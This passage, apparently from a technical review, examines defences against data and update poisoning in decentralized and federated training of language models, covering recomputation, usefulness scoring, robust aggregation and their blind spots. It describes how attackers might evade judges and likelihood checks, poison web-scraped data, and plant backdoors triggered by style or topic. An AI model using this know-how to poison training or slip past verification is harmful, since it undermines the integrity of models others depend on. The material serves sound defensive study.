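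The share of malicious participants mattered less when participants could choose their own problems, because the attacker then supplied every answer to a problem. The attacker could mix poisoned solutions with deliberate nonsense to give the poisoned ones a high advantage. When everyone answered the same problems, the attack failed if very few participants were malicious. Keeping the answer key secret did not help against the two attacks tested, because the attacker could solve each problem several times and take the most common answer.

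None of these attackers tried to evade the defences. A more capable attacker might add text that tricks the judge into approving an answer, as Blagoev and colleagues note, or write poisoned text using only words that pass the likelihood check. The experiments used small models and made a quarter of the participants malicious, so the results show what is possible more than what is likely in a large run.

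INTELLECT-2's checks are stricter than the likelihood check, but they may have the same weakness. The activation record proves that an answer passed through the right model, but not that the model wrote it. The test of word probabilities can catch some text the model didn't write, but a few unlikely words in a long answer might not change the overall pattern enough to fail it. An attacker who selects from many genuine answers is even harder to detect. Blagoev and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed for each answer and making the arithmetic exactly repeatable. The model could then give only one valid answer to each problem, so the attacker would have nothing to select from.

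### Correct work on poisoned data

Unlike robust aggregation, recomputation can detect a false update however close it is to the honest ones. It can expose even the attack in *A Little Is Enough*, because a validator with the right mini-batch can compute the correct gradient. Robust aggregation, however, can limit the damage from a false update even if nobody can check the work. Gorbunov and colleagues used both, with clipping to limit the harm attackers could do before validators caught them.

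| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the work | Known data and a repeatable procedure | Poison in the data, false work between checks |
| Scoring usefulness | Representative test data | Backdoors in useful updates |
| Robust aggregation | Usually an honest majority with similar data | Small coordinated shifts, backdoors |

Recomputation cannot detect poison in the training data. If someone has placed a few hundred poisoned documents on the web and the project collects them, every honest worker's gradient will still match the validator's. The Covenant-72B project trained its model mostly on web text, which it prepared in advance and shared with the workers. Gauntlet rewards workers for training on the text it assigns them, whether or not that text is clean. A project can verify that every worker has the same file, but someone still has to check the file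 for poison.

In federated fine-tuning of language models, the server cannot check clients' updates by recomputing them in the usual way, because clients train on private text that the server must not see. Even a cryptographic proof of correct training would not expose a malicious client that follows the training procedure exactly but uses examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

The server could still apply a robust rule, but it would have to distinguish this client from honest ones whose text is in another language or about an unusual subject. Testing the combined model on harmful requests is more direct, though it can miss a backdoor if the tests leave out the trigger. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that a trigger can be a style of sentence or a whole topic, such as politics, as well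 as a fixed word. Searching the text for suspicious strings would therefore not be enough.
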